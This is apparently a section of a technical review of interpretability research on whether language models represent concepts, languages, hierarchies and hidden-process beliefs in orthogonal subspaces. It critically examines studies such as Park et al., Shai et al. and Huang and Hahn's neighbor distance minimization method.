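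Joy and sadness are not orthogonal in Gemma. Their cosine is positive and about ten times the typical chance value of 0.022. Park and colleagues' theory predicts a positive cosine if joy and sadness are both kinds of emotion, as it does for mammal and bird.

We also have a general reason not to expect opposite vectors. If the vector for sadness were minus the vector for joy, anything that made joy words less likely would make sadness words more likely. But a sentence about arithmetic makes both unlikely, and "When she heard the news, she felt" makes both likely. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that Park and colleagues similarly argued by email that some contexts should promote both "sad" and "joy", so the two need not be anti-correlated.

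When a transformation makes opposites look orthogonal, one can still steer a model, meaning push it toward or away from a concept, by using the difference between the two vectors. Adding joy minus sadness favors joy words over sadness words, and subtracting it does the reverse. The male–female vector of the earlier experiments is a difference of this kind, whereas "joy" here is a vector for a single category. Golechha and colleagues remained concerned that such a transformation rules out steering in both directions along one vector, but they compared two category vectors and expected them to behave like the two ends of a contrast.

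### Overlaps between languages

*When Language Representations Interact*, by Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, looks for exceptions to near-orthogonality among four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each of the 28 possible pairs, they averaged the differences between translated words in the whitened output space of Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

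Two contrasts that share a language, such as English–French and English–German, would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the languages were unrelated, as with the verb contrasts that share "accept". The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs, and 168 of these share a language. The other 210 share no language, so they are more informative. Marinov and colleagues report that most of them are nearly orthogonal.

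Family resemblance would explain why the exceptions follow known relationships between languages. If the Romance languages share one component and the Germanic languages share another, the German–French and Dutch–Spanish contrasts both include the difference between these components, so they should overlap even though they have no language in common. But overlap can also have other causes. German contrasts overlapped with a contrast for capitalization, which Marinov and colleagues attribute to the German rule of capitalizing nouns, and poorly represented languages had larger overlaps. The comparison also has no numerical chance baseline, so it is hard to say how large an overlap must be to need an explanation.

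Two of their other tests avoid measuring words along axes that those same words helped define. In the first, they projected each word pair onto a direction estimated from only the other pairs. For most language pairs, the projections were clearly higher than those of random word pairs, though the difference was smaller for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. In the second, they projected the model's context vectors for passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia onto each contrast. Contrasts involving French or Spanish separated the passages well. The Italian–Portuguese contrast, which involves neither language, also separated them, but less well, while male–female and German–English did not. An overlap between output-word vectors therefore also appears when the model processes ordinary text.

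The study also found that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron nearly orthogonal to the vector for the Germanic family. Given the nonsense tests, this is weak evidence, because four category vectors almost always form a tetrahedron, and vectors from unrelated word lists would also be nearly orthogonal to the parent vector.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart agree that the hierarchical geometry is real, but they derive it from how often words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the probabilities of the single words. Their measure of association is

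Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

which is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts. Earlier work showed that word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns word vectors from neighboring words, produces vectors whose dot products approximate M. Geometry in word2vec can therefore be predicted from word counts.

Nava and Wyart found that M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet hierarchy. Their fitted curve multiplies M by about 0.29 at each step. Bird and animal are one step apart, so their vectors should have a cosine of about 0.29. Bird and fish are two steps apart, through animal, so theirs should have a cosine of about 0.08.

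In this model, orthogonality between a parent and its refinements comes almost for free. Let b and f be the vectors for bird and fish, and let their average, p = (b + f)/2, stand for the parent category. Then b − p = (b − f)/2, and

p · (b − p) = (|b|² − |f|²) / 4

This is zero whenever b and f have the same length, whatever the angle between them. If the word "animal" also counts toward the parent's average, the fitted curve gives a cosine of −0.04, which is still close to zero. Nava and Wyart ran Park and colleagues' test on vectors built only from the fitted curve, with separate random 70% samples of words for each category. The cosines were again near zero, while those for randomly chosen parents were not. So a model that represents only how strongly pairs of words are associated passes the test.

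Nava and Wyart's theory also makes a prediction that would not hold for nonsense categories. Suppose a symmetric hierarchy divides organisms into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the main directions along which the word vectors vary must line up with the branches. All the words have the same sign along the first direction, while plants and animals have opposite signs along the second. The next two directions separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions always account for at least as much variation as finer ones.

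They tested this on 15-word hierarchies sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 hierarchies for each starting word. For each hierarchy, they compared the subspaces spanned by the k strongest predicted directions and the k strongest measured directions, using the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. Random subspaces would score k/15. Both word2vec and Gemma-2B scored well above a baseline with shuffled words.

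The result for Gemma was similar with and without whitening, so whitening can't be responsible for the pattern. This addresses the critique more directly than Park and colleagues' own controls. Parent–child orthogonality in Gemma did depend on whitening, unlike the hierarchical pattern. The result suggests this is because the orthogonality requires siblings of matching length, which whitening helps to provide.

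Nava and Wyart conclude that this organization may be useful to a model but is not driven by its function. Their evidence supports the second claim less well than the first. They show that word counts are enough to produce the geometry in word2vec, and that Gemma has the same geometry, but their theory doesn't yet cover the training of transformers, where other pressures could contribute. Still, their theory means that orthogonality is not enough to infer a purpose. Park and colleagues derived orthogonality from the requirement that one can change "animal" without affecting "mammal versus bird". If symmetric word statistics produce the same angles anyway, finding those angles is not evidence that the model meets the requirement.

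### Hierarchies inside the model

Whether a model uses hierarchical information is easier to test in its middle layers, because an edit there can still affect later layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, does this with chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. For each level, they fitted a linear map from the child's activation to its parent's. They then ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

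Sakata and colleagues tested these directions on branches they hadn't used for fitting. For example, they fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They also tried to change the model's answers. To move Paris to Germany, they subtracted the "part of France" direction from the activation for "Paris" and added the "part of Germany" direction, at every layer. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with those for a simpler method, which averages the activations of a parent's children, in brackets:

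| Domain | Correct parent identified | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% (41%) | 67% (42%) |
| Research topics | 52% (29%) | 35% (5%) |
| People | 89% (47%) | 65% (10%) |
| Organizations | 93% (35%) | 57% (7%) |
| Organisms | 72% (44%) | 57% (18%) |

These figures cover only facts that the model already answered correctly. For those facts, they are better evidence that hierarchical information affects a model's output than anything from the output-word vectors. But they are not evidence of orthogonality, because the method never requires a parent's direction to be perpendicular to what distinguishes its children, and changing a parent successfully does not show that everything else stayed the same.

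The closest result to a claim about separation is that each domain has its own subspace of 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Unrelated subspaces of this size would also be far from parallel. Two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a mean squared cosine of 0.05 and a smallest principal angle of about 64 degrees, so the domains would count as separate only if their subspaces overlapped less than random ones do.

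## Networks trained on data with known independent parts

It is hard to judge how separate a language model's subspaces are, partly because nobody knows in advance which subspaces it should have. Researchers have to choose the concepts, estimate their directions and interpret the angles, and at each step they could find structure that isn't there. Artificial training data removes much of this choice. If we build the data from independent parts, we know how many parts there are and how many dimensions each one needs, so we can predict the number and size of the subspaces before measuring anything.

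### Groups of features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn tested a simple case with the 2022 toy model, which compresses features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them with a ReLU. Their model had 12 dimensions for 40 features, which were split into two groups of 20. In each input, each group independently has a 75% chance of containing exactly one active feature, with a random strength between 0 and 1, and otherwise contains none.

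After training, features in the same group overlapped, while features in different groups were always orthogonal. Each group occupied five dimensions, and the network explained 94% of the features' variance. Chance can't account for the orthogonality, because two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 12-dimensional space have a mean squared cosine of 5/12, or 0.42, while orthogonal subspaces have a mean squared cosine of 0.

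This happens because of which features occur together. Two features from the same group are never active together, so the ReLU can remove any negative interference between them. But whenever a feature is active, there is a 75% chance that a feature from the other group is active too, and any overlap between their vectors then distorts the values read out for both. Setting every cosine between the groups to zero removes this error. It also makes the two subspaces orthogonal, because every vector in a subspace is a linear combination of its group's feature vectors.

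A LessWrong discussion, *toy models and tegum products*, gives a similar intuition. One participant was puzzled that networks form separate blocks when they could spread small overlaps across all the dimensions. Adam Jermyn replied that the vectors have to be orthogonal if the interference has to be exactly zero.

Huang and Hahn's variations support this explanation. When they made each group inactive 75% of the time, both groups were active in only 6% of inputs, down from 56%, and the groups became less orthogonal. They also split the 40 features into two groups of 5 and two groups of 15. With 12 dimensions, the groups were again close to orthogonal. With 10, there was too little room for this, and the two larger groups shared dimensions. Each feature in those groups is active only 5% of the time, compared with 15% in the smaller groups, so errors in reading it matter less. With 16 dimensions,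 some features became orthogonal even within their group.

Orthogonality therefore depends on how many dimensions are available for the features, as well as on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar in a network with two dimensions and three pairs of features that tended to occur together. The network could not make them orthogonal, so it placed the two features of each pair side by side.

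### Beliefs about hidden processes

The toy model receives its features as separate inputs, but a language model has to infer features from a sequence of tokens. Shai and colleagues designed their experiments to include this inference.

The training data comes from *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The best way to predict the next token is to track the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. We call this list of probabilities a *belief*.

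One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens (0, 1 and 2). Before any token arrives, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With the settings that Shai and colleagues use, it becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after one 0 and about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) after two. The three probabilities add to one, so beliefs vary in only two dimensions and lie within a triangle. Simplex, the research group behind this work, reports that the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal inside that triangle, and that the activations of transformers trained on the sequences form the same fractal.

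The task doesn't require this, so it is a finding about what training produces. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), which introduced the approach, mentions a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of these prediction tasks perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

Now suppose that several processes, or *factors*, run at once. A network could represent its beliefs about them in two ways:

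- The *joint representation* has a probability for every combination of hidden states. Five factors with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The probabilities add up to one, so the representation varies in 242 dimensions.
- The *factored representation* has a separate belief for each factor. Each belief varies in two dimensions, for a total of 10.

Adding factors widens the gap. Ten such factors would need 59,048 dimensions in the joint representation and 20 in the factored one.

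The factored representation is sufficient if the factors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know the tokens so far, learning the state of one factor gives us no more information about the others. For example, one factor might be in state A or B, and another in state C or D. If A has probability 0.8 and C has probability 0.5, independence gives 0.4 for AC, 0.4 for AD, 0.1 for BC and 0.1 for BD, so we can recover all four probabilities from 0.8 and 0.5.

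If the parts are not independent, a factored representation loses the correlation between them. Suppose the first part is A or B, the second is C or D, and only AC and BD occur, each with probability 0.5. The factored representation contains 0.5 for A and 0.5 for C, just as it would if all four combinations were equally likely. Predictions that depend on the correlation therefore get worse.

Shai and colleagues predict that transformers tend to give each factor its own orthogonal subspace, even when a joint representation would allow better predictions. They call this the *factored world hypothesis*. Their argument about saving dimensions supports only the claim that the factors occupy separate dimensions. Orthogonality needs its own evidence, because two planes can meet at an angle of 30 degrees and still span four dimensions, and a linear readout can still recover each belief exactly.

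### Five factors in one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues combined three Mess3 processes with two called Bloch Walks. A Bloch Walk has four tokens. No finite set of hidden states can generate it, but two numbers are again enough to summarize everything relevant to predicting it. At each step, each of the five processes emits a sub-token, and the network receives the combination as a single integer, with no indication that it has five parts. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433.

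The main model was a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, trained to predict the next token in sequences of eight. Shai and colleagues recovered all five beliefs using linear regression on the activations after the last layer. This result fits both representations, because the probability of one factor's state is a sum of joint probabilities, and a linear map can compute sums.

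The number of dimensions does distinguish the factored representation from the joint one. Here, this is the number of principal components (the perpendicular directions with the most variance) needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. The factored representation should need 10. The joint representation should need 135, fewer than 242 because many directions have little variance. The untrained network used about 100. During training the number fell below 10, then rose and leveled off at 11.

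The full joint representation needs 135 dimensions, so this model could not have held it in its 120-dimensional stream. Runs with 480 dimensions, which is more than enough, are more informative, and their results were similar. Training on sequences of 33 or 101 tokens also made no meaningful difference.

The count is strong evidence against the joint representation, but the output layer may be part of the reason the network doesn't use it. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each factor. The output layer's dot products correspond to these logarithms, so the layer can use the five factors' separate contributions directly, whereas joint probabilities would first have to be converted to logarithms. The joint representation is therefore unlikely in the last layer, whatever the network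 does elsewhere.

After training, the embedding matrix, which turns each token into its first activation vector, had only about 12 non-negligible singular values. We would expect this number if each token's vector were a sum of five sub-token vectors. Three of the sub-tokens have three possible values, which need two dimensions each, and the other two have four, which need three dimensions each, for a total of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Different principal components separated the tokens by the sub-tokens of different factors. The embedding therefore already represented the hidden parts of each token.

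### Are the five planes orthogonal?

To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues used a *vary-one* procedure:

1. Fix the sub-token sequences of four factors and let the fifth vary.
2. Record the activations and subtract their mean, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors.
3. Repeat this for many choices of the fixed sequences and pool the results.
4. Take the top principal components of the pooled data as the fifth factor's subspace.

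They then compared the subspaces in two ways. First, they added up the dimensions that each factor needs to reach 95% of its variance, and compared the sum with the number needed for all the vary-one data pooled together. In the untrained network the sum was far larger than the pooled number, so the factors had to be sharing directions. After training the sum was 14 and the pooled number was 12, which Shai and colleagues interpret as approximate orthogonality. The Bloch Walks needed four dimensions each instead of the predicted two, which would explain why the sum was 14 rather than the predicted 10.

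This comparison gives little information about angles. It relies on treating subspaces as orthogonal if they share no direction, but the "cat" and "happy" lines from earlier share no direction and are 45 degrees apart. For two lines with equal variance, the pooled number drops from two to one only if the angle is below about 26 degrees, so any angle from there to 90 degrees gives a count of two.

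The gap between the sum of 14 and the pooled count of 12 isn't evidence against exact orthogonality either. Each factor's count includes the minor directions needed to reach its own 95%, and the pooled data can reach 95% without the weakest of these, even if the subspaces are orthogonal.

The second comparison measures the angles between subspaces. It takes the top k components for each of two factors and averages the squared cosines of the principal angles, so 0 means the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 means one contains the other. In untrained networks, the overlap was substantial for every k. During training it dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only for the first two components. Each subspace was predicted to be two-dimensional, and activations projected onto the planes spanned by these two components also showed most of the predicted belief geometry. This is good evidence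 that the planes represent the intended factors.

Shai and colleagues used an ensemble of randomly initialized networks as their baseline. If the factors overlap less after training than in that baseline, training has separated them. But factors in an untrained network overlap far more than random planes do, so the trained factors could overlap less than the baseline and still be no closer to orthogonal than random planes.

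Two random planes in d dimensions have an average overlap of 2/d. This is 2/120, or 0.017, in the full residual stream, but 2/12, or 0.17, in the roughly 12 dimensions that the trained network uses. If two of the trained planes had an overlap of 0.02, this would be unremarkable compared with random planes in 120 dimensions, where about two-thirds of pairs have an overlap that small. It would be strong evidence of orthogonality compared with random planes in 12 dimensions, where fewer than 2% of pairs do. The difference between the two comparisons would be much larger if all ten pairs of trained planes had overlaps that small.

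There is a good argument for using 120 dimensions to set the baseline. If a network put each of the five factors in a random plane of its residual stream, its activations would vary in exactly ten dimensions and its planes would overlap by 0.017 on average. It would pass both the dimension test and the angle test without any pressure toward orthogonality. On this view, the activations vary in few dimensions because there are only five planes, so using that low dimension to set the baseline is circular.

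The argument for 12 is based on the order of events during training. The activations first collapsed into fewer than ten dimensions, too few for five separate planes, and then spread out. If the factors were crowded together in that small space, something must have pushed them apart, and reaching near-zero overlap from there would be more impressive.

Narrower networks could help settle the question, because random planes overlap more in fewer dimensions. In a 16-dimensional residual stream, they would overlap by 0.125 on average, even if the network used all the available space. The narrowest transformers that Shai and colleagues trained had 48 dimensions, where the chance level is only 0.04. So far, their evidence is strong for separate planes but considerably weaker for a tendency to make those planes orthogonal.

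### Data that does not fully factor

Shai and colleagues also tested two kinds of data in which the factors are not independent. In the first, the factors formed a chain, and each factor's sub-token determined which version of the next process ran at that step. For example, the first factor's sub-token selected one of three sets of transition probabilities for the second Mess3 process. The token reveals every sub-token, so an observer knows which versions ran and can still update its belief about each factor separately. The factors are therefore conditionally independent, and the network again used about 10 dimensions. Shai and colleagues report angles only for the fully independent factors, so this run supports factoring but doesn't test orthogonality.

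The second kind of data breaks conditional independence with noise. With probability ε, a random token replaces the real one, and the observer can't tell when this happens. If a token contains a sub-token that is very plausible for the first factor, the whole token is more likely to be real, so its other sub-tokens are more likely to carry information too. Beliefs about different factors therefore become correlated, and the factored representation loses some of the information needed for the best prediction.

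At every noise level, from 0.1% to 50%, the network's representation first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With noise of up to 5%, the final representation differed only slightly from the noise-free one. With noise of 10% or more, the network then gradually used more dimensions and its predictions improved. Even at 50%, the distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

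Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, meaning that training favors it even when it makes predictions worse. The results are also consistent with a more general explanation, that the network first learns whatever lowers the error fastest. Such a network would also learn the separate beliefs first, because they take only 10 dimensions and provide much of the improvement in prediction, while the correlations are spread over the remaining 232 and each adds little. In the noise-free run, the activations occupied fewer than ten dimensions before spreading to 11, which may reflect this process. A sharper test would use data in which some correlation between factors matters more for prediction than the factors' separate states. If the network still learned the separate states first, a bias toward factoring would be the better explanation.

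The results for older architectures are weaker. Shai and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update an internal state. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed 10 of them to explain 95% of the variance, as the transformers did, but one with 64 dimensions needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with added machinery for retaining information, spread its variance similarly with only 32 dimensions. A recurrent network with 256 dimensions had room for the joint representation, but its representation was still closer to the factored one. All of these networks represented the five beliefs linearly. Factoring is not unique to transformers, but the close match to 10 dimensions doesn't hold for every architecture.

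### Independence or every combination

Hardly any two properties of real text are statistically independent. For example, French and English texts probably differ in how often they use the past tense. If networks represented features orthogonally only when the features were fully independent, results from artificial data would have little relevance to language.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives a weaker condition for a related kind of separation. The paper analyzes networks whose neurons can't have negative activity and whose training penalizes both activity and weights. It derives when each neuron in the best such network responds to only one variable. If every neuron does, the vectors representing any two variables have no nonzero coordinates in common, so they are exactly orthogonal.

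In this setting, whether a neuron mixes variables depends mostly on whether their extreme values occur together. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries just one of them needs an offset of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A neuron that carries their sum needs an offset of 2 if both variables are ever −1 at the same time. The penalty for an offset is its square, so the mixed neuron has a penalty of 4, while two separate neurons have a lower total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the low values never coincide and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1.2, and mixing has the lower penalty, 1.44.

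The exact condition also depends on the correlation between the variables, but Dorrell and colleagues prove that the variables separate whenever all combinations of their extreme values occur, however strongly the variables are correlated. In one artificial dataset, removing a single data point switched the best solution from separate to mixed. In nonlinear networks, removing the extreme combinations caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left them in place. One of these networks had to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region the pixel was. It separated the two variables only when the constraints on activity and weights were applied.

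By this account, "French" and "past tense" could have orthogonal vectors even though they are correlated, because texts with every combination exist. But Prieto and colleagues found that the vectors of correlated words overlap in their networks, and that the overlap helps. The two results apply to different cases, since Dorrell and colleagues assume more neurons than variables and perfect reconstruction, whereas Prieto and colleagues stored 10,000 words in far fewer dimensions. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, using 12 features with correlations that run around a circle like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them all orthogonal, so the geometry no longer reflected the correlations.

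The same data can therefore produce a circle, opposite pairs or full orthogonality. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that interpreting an observed arrangement requires considering the training objective and the statistics of the features.

### From five factors to a language model

The networks in the experiments on hidden processes had plenty of room to keep features orthogonal, since the beliefs needed only ten dimensions of a residual stream with 120 or 480. Shai and colleagues also trained without weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay encourages related features to overlap. Developers usually do train language models with weight decay, and even a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 orthogonal planes.

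The tokens were also unusually informative. Each one revealed the current sub-token of all five factors, so the network could separate the factors in its embedding matrix. A word such as "the" reveals almost nothing about a text's topic, its author's mood or the tense of the next verb, so a language model has to infer these from many tokens. The sequences had only eight tokens in the main experiments and 101 in the longer runs, which is still short for ordinary text.

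Shai and colleagues built the independence into their data, which is the biggest difference from ordinary text. They knew the five factors, could vary one while fixing the other four, and could calculate the right belief for any sequence. No one has a list of the factors behind ordinary text or knows whether they are conditionally independent. A writer's nationality, for example, affects spelling, vocabulary and choice of subject, and a reader who is unsure of the nationality will have correlated beliefs about all three. The noise experiments suggest that a network might approximate such data with separate factors and then add the correlations that matter most.

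Shai and colleagues argue that the largest models should face extreme pressure to factor their representations, because the joint representation grows exponentially with the number of factors and no residual stream could hold it. This is a good reason to expect large models not to represent every combination separately. But it is no reason to expect the factors to occupy orthogonal subspaces, since planes that meet at 60 degrees save as many dimensions as planes that meet at right angles.

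Researchers have begun to look for beliefs of this kind in real language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups the directions learned by an SAE into candidate subspaces and looks for activations that fill a simplex, as beliefs about three or more hidden states would. After checking the method on a transformer trained on several known processes, the study applied it to Google's Gemma-2-9B and identified 13 candidates. A simplex can also appear when several SAE directions happen to span one, so the study tested whether an activation's position in the simplex carried predictive information beyond that of any single direction. Three of the 13 had a highly significant advantage near the corners, and four had one in the interior. The study describes this evidence as preliminary, and it concerns the shape within each subspace, not whether different subspaces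 are orthogonal.

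## Searching language models for orthogonal subspaces

Researchers can't fix four hidden factors and vary a fifth in ordinary text, so they have to search for subspaces in a language model using activation vectors alone. Huang and Hahn developed a method for this called *neighbor distance minimization* (NDM), which divides the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces without a predefined list of concepts.

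### Rotate, cut and merge

NDM works on one layer at a time:

1. Collect activation vectors and multiply each by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
2. Cut the rotated coordinates into blocks. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the method starts with 24 blocks of 32.
3. Within each block, find every vector's nearest neighbor. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbors, summed over the blocks.
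4. At intervals, estimate the *mutual information* between each pair of blocks, which measures how much the coordinates in one reveal about those in the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions, merge pairs above a threshold, and continue training.
5. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

With the best settings, the search for neighbors covered about 410,000 activations, and each layer of GPT-2 ended up with 11 to 13 blocks.

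The earlier example with three languages in a plane and two tenses on a line shows why short distances indicate a good cut. Suppose we have 10,000 texts, each with one language and one tense, and the strength of each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected distances to the nearest neighbor are:

| Cut | In the plane | On the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language plane and tense line | 0.00015 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 |
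| First and third coordinates, and second coordinate | 0.0082 | 0.00009 | 0.0083 |

In the language plane, all the points lie on three lines, so they are close together. In the mixed plane, every combination of language and tense strength gives a different point, and these spread over a rectangle. The wrong cut makes the total distance about 33 times as long.

Huang and Hahn also give a statistical reason for the method. The *total correlation* of the blocks is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. It is zero only if the blocks are independent. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so a rotation that lowers the sum of the blocks' entropies lowers their total correlation by the same amount. A standard estimate of a block's entropy is its dimension times the average logarithm of the nearest-neighbor distance, plus a constant. NDM leaves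 out the logarithm and the dimension, so its link to total correlation is only heuristic. Huang and Hahn tried including the logarithm, but it didn't help.

The idea has precedents in *independent subspace analysis*, which separates mixed signals into independent groups. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005) applied neighbor distances to that problem in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*.

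NDM recovered the groups, or came close, on Huang and Hahn's toy models with grouped features. The groups in these models were all clearly orthogonal, so the results don't show what NDM returns when groups overlap.

### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

There is no list of correct subspaces for real models, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small computes the answer. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by identifying the name that has already appeared twice and predicting the other one. In the second, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

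The tests use *subspace patching*. To find where the model stores the starting year, Huang and Hahn run the model on the sentence above and on a version that starts in 1701. They replace one block's coordinates in the first run with those from the second, rotate the result back, and let the later layers finish. If the block carries the year, the total probability of valid answers drops. For the names task, they measure how much the correct name's advantage over the other name drops. They patch at points in the network after the model has gathered the information but before it uses it.

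If one block carries the information, patching that block should have a large effect and patching any other should have almost none. Huang and Hahn measure this with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality. For effects Δ₁ to Δₛ in S blocks, it is

G = (the sum of |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| over all i and j) / (2S × the sum of the effects)

The coefficient is 0 if all the effects are equal and close to 1 if a single block has the whole effect. In the year test, patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5.4 points, and the other eleven were below 2, which gives a coefficient of 0.72. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 good.

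A cut could score well just by having one very large block, or by putting most of the variance in a few blocks. Huang and Hahn therefore also calculate the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing it by the block's variance. NDM averaged 0.71 over all five tests and all three versions of the coefficient. A random rotation and the model's original coordinates each scored 0.21, and the better of two cuts along principal components scored 0.38.

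The strongest baseline, at 0.56, used clusters of similar SAE latents. The table compares it with NDM, giving the raw score first, then the scores adjusted for dimension and for variance:

| Information | NDM | SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
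| The repeated name itself | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| Starting year | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

In layer 8, Huang and Hahn's method had worse raw scores than the SAE clusters for both pieces of information, and a worse variance-adjusted score for one of them. The raw score of 0.50 for the repeated name means several blocks had substantial effects. The score of 0.38 probably has a different cause, because the block with the largest effect in that test also contains a direction along which activations vary greatly in length, and dividing by this variance hides much of the effect.

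Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using the same five tests, so its score of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. But tuning doesn't explain NDM's advantage over SAE clusters, which they also tuned on these tests. They tried 24 combinations of settings for NDM, which scored from 0.52 to 0.71, and 22 of them beat the best score for SAE clusters.

The choice of text affected the score more than one would expect if the model had a single natural way to divide into orthogonal subspaces. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when Huang and Hahn replaced their usual dataset, MiniPile, with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data. They suspect that MiniPile worked better because it is more varied.

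### What the blocks contain

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn take one activation, search about a million others for ones that point in a similar direction within the block, and look for what the corresponding texts have in common. In layer 4, one block of 64 dimensions consistently encoded the previous token. Patching it had an effect of 3.60 in the first test, while no other block's effect exceeded 0.03. Other blocks encoded the position in the text, the general topic, and whether a word had appeared before.

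Five other blocks in the layer all encoded slightly different information about the last few tokens. Together they took up 512 of the 768 dimensions, so NDM did not find blocks with clearly distinct roles in two-thirds of the space. Huang and Hahn could not interpret two other blocks in this layer, or four of the thirteen in layer 9.

### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

Huang and Hahn also tested NDM on two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. No one has traced these models' mechanisms in as much detail, so the test uses prompts in which two sources of information disagree. One prompt contains the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and, later, a question about which prize he won. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training.

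Each prompt had two altered versions. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the remembered fact but leaves the statement in the prompt usable. Replacing only the first mention breaks the link to that statement but leaves the remembered fact. If separate subspaces handle the remembered fact and the statement in the prompt, some blocks should matter for one kind of replacement and not the other.

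Qwen originally gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching one block of 256 dimensions with activations from the first altered version raised this to 100%, the same rate as patching the entire space. Patching the same block from the second version left the rate of remembered answers unchanged. Another block, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the prompt. Gemma also had blocks where one kind of patching had a strong effect and the other had a negligible effect. When the blocks came from random rotations, principal components or the original coordinates, a block that mattered for one source usually mattered for the other too.

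Cutting Qwen's original coordinates into blocks already gives many subspaces with low mutual information, but these blocks didn't separate the two sources well. Low mutual information alone therefore doesn't explain NDM's result.

Huang and Hahn caution that a block could affect how the model uses the prompt without containing the fact itself. For example, it may encode that a name has been repeated. They chose the layers after preliminary experiments and selected the best of several merging thresholds for each model. Even if the space were divided perfectly, some blocks might affect both sources, because the two mechanisms might use some of the same information.

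### Imposing orthogonality and finding it

NDM requires R to be an orthogonal matrix, so the subspaces it finds are orthogonal however the network represents features. The tests show that useful orthogonal partitions exist, which isn't trivial because random partitions do badly. But the tests don't show that the network's own feature subspaces are orthogonal.

Take the "cat" and "happy" example again, with representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Cut the space into its first and second coordinates and patch each one for a happy cat, which is at (1.6, 0.8):

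| Replacement text | Coordinate patched | Result | "Cat" reading | "Happy" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat that isn't happy, (1, 0) | First | (1, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1 |
| A cat that isn't happy, (1, 0) | Second | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Something happy that isn't a cat, (0.6, 0.8) | First | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| Something happy that isn't a cat, (0.6, 0.8) | Second | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |

If we test for "happy" with the first replacement text, only the second coordinate affects the "happy" reading, and if we test for "cat" with the other text, only the first coordinate affects the "cat" reading. Each effect is concentrated entirely in one coordinate, even though the features are far from orthogonal. The problem shows up only in the reading that each test leaves unmeasured. For example, removing "happy" by patching the second coordinate raises "cat" from 1 to 1.6.

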